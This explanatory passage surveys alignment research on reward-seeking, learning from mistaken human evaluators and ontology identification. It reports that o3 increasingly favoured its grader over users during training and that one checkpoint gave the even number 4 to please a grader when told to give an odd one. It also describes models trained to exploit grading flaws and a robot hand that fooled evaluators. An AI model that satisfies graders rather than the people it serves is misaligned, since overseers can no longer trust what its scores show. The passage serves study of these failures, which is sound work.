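A language model's grader is also a kind of measurement, and the o3 study described earlier separated "satisfy the grader" from "do what users or developers want". *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains why this took two copies of each model.

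Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, and the model starts to use more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, it may have inferred that users like comprehensions, or it may use them more because it has just read so much about them.

The researchers therefore fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another party prefers ordinary loops. A second copy read the reverse. The *grader gap* is

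(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the other party prefers them).

Both copies have read about comprehensions, so the effect of familiarity alone should largely cancel out. The model sides with the grader if the gap is positive and with the other party if it is negative.

The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. Over o3's training, the gap tended to grow when the grader was one of the two parties, while the model's preference between any two other parties stayed small. The gap also grew in the promise-breaking test described earlier. In another evaluation, a late checkpoint had to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

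To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading, and the trained version had a gap of 86 points, against 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the habit less deeply. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one each to favour the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's largest gap was for the party it had been trained to favour.

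This method can separate two goals without waiting for a situation where they conflict, and nobody has to interpret the model's features. The model only has to represent the grader and the other party separately and act on what it believes about them. But people have to name both goals and write convincing documents about them, which they can't do if a goal depends on a concept they lack.

Two named goals may also be too few. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several nearby motives are at least about as plausible as wanting reward. The grader gap doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. The method could also become less reliable. One reader asked Højmark and colleagues whether it works partly because models have had no reason to distrust the documents, since developers don't yet use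 such tests in training.

### Learning from people who misjudge what the agent did

People often give feedback on what they think an agent did. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes believed the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their approval taught the robot to put its hand in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the approval as feedback on what the evaluators believed the hand had done, which was grasp the ball.

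In their theory, each behaviour has a list of feature strengths, and its value is the sum of those strengths, weighted by how much the evaluator cares about each feature. The evaluator's rating is calculated with the same weights, but with the strengths the evaluator perceives. The table uses the perceived strengths from one of their examples, about code. The ratings are based on assumed weights of −5 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

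| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

D has a vulnerability that the evaluator missed. A learner that has only A to D and treats the ratings as accurate would conclude that vulnerabilities do no harm, because D scored as well as valid code should. If the learner instead knows what the evaluator perceived, it can work out the weights for the other three features, but any weight on vulnerabilities would fit the ratings, including one that rewards them.

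Adding E, where the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, lets the learner determine the weight. E's rating is 5 points below that of valid code with no perceived flaw, so the weight must be −5. The learner can then correct D's rating from 3 to −2. The evaluator doesn't have to be right every time, as long as the learner knows what the evaluator perceived.

In general, the remaining ambiguity consists of every change to the weights that would change the value of some behaviour without changing any rating. This ambiguity disappears if the true feature list of every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator perceived.

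In practice, nobody can write down exactly which features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré therefore introduce *covering*. One model of an evaluator's beliefs covers another if it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the other can. If a model covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity, it gives the right values even though the true model remains unknown. A broader model is more likely to cover the truth, but covering never reduces the ambiguity and may increase it. Larger sets of hypotheses involve the same trade-off.

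Prior knowledge can remove some of the extra ambiguity. In another of their examples, a robot hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. Suppose a reward function gives +1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. The two positions look identical from below, so their rewards cancel out in the ratings and no feedback could rule this function out. The problem disappears if the learner assumes that people don't care about the grid's orientation. That is reasonable for a button, but in the dog example, assuming that mirror images are equivalent leads to the dog's death.

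Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a capable AI model to obtain a covering model. One version of the AI model would process everything the agent did, while another would process only what the evaluator saw and should share the evaluator's blind spots. The learner would use the ratings to fit a linear reward function to the second version's features, then apply that function to the first version's features. They suggest creating the blind spots by hiding information from the model, prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable checkpoint. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and the paper includes no experiments.

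The theory guarantees success if a linear translation exists from the AI's features to the evaluator's, for both what happened and what the evaluator believed. Nobody has to find that translation, so the AI may have many features that people can't interpret. But evaluators must recognise each kind of problem that matters at least some of the time. If they never perceive a kind of harm, their ratings contain no information about it, and a richer world model can't supply that information.

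### Extending a concept without further answers

If people can answer only easy questions, perhaps software could learn a concept from those and extend it to harder cases. This is the problem of *automated ontology identification*. *Implications of automated ontology identification* doubts that any method could do it safely. Suppose an AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show after a plan, and people can reliably judge whether the diamond is still there for simple plans. The method searches the AI's intermediate calculations for a rule, the *reporter*, that answers the question. The essay asks for two guarantees:

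- The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no".
- It correctly answers "yes" for at least one case that is too hard for people.

The new "yes" is certain to be correct, so it can be added to the training data, and the method can run again on the larger set. If the method can always find at least one more such case, it can stop only when it answers every case correctly.

The paper considers this implausible because people choose how to extend their concepts according to what they want. Its example is a paragliding event that separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified this pilot in several ways, and they chose one that suited the event's purpose. A method trained only on factual questions would have no information about such purposes, so it is hard to see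 how it could extend the concept correctly.

This is an informal argument, and the paper gives no proof of impossibility. It assumes that at every stage some AI can be found whose calculations contain a simple rule for answering new cases. One reader identified this assumption as the main source of the paradox, because it presupposes that the information is available.

Others objected to the repetition. Each round might add only trivial cases. For example, a method that judges whether an essay is about astrology could learn to ignore one more blank space at the end each time, and never handle a new kind of essay. Small errors also accumulate. If each round has a 99.9% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 rounds are all right is about 37%. Repetition also can't create information, so at best it works out what the original answers already implied.

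One commenter suggested a simpler argument that leads back to ambiguity tracking. Suppose every easy question has the same answer in two possible worlds, but a hard question has different answers. A method that must never wrongly say "yes" has to say "no" to the hard question in both worlds. A reporter that answers "yes" only when every surviving hypothesis agrees would do this. It could extend a concept only as far as its hypotheses agree.

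An agent with such a reporter may not need to settle every strange case. It can choose a plan that leaves the diamond alone, without deciding whether it would still be "the diamond" after being taken apart and rebuilt molecule by molecule. But it must recognise which cases are strange. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless even if no training example shows the dog in that position, while mirroring it is fatal. Mirroring a diamond changes nothing that its owner cares about. A rule against all unfamiliar changes would forbid too much, and a narrower rule requires knowing what people value in each thing.
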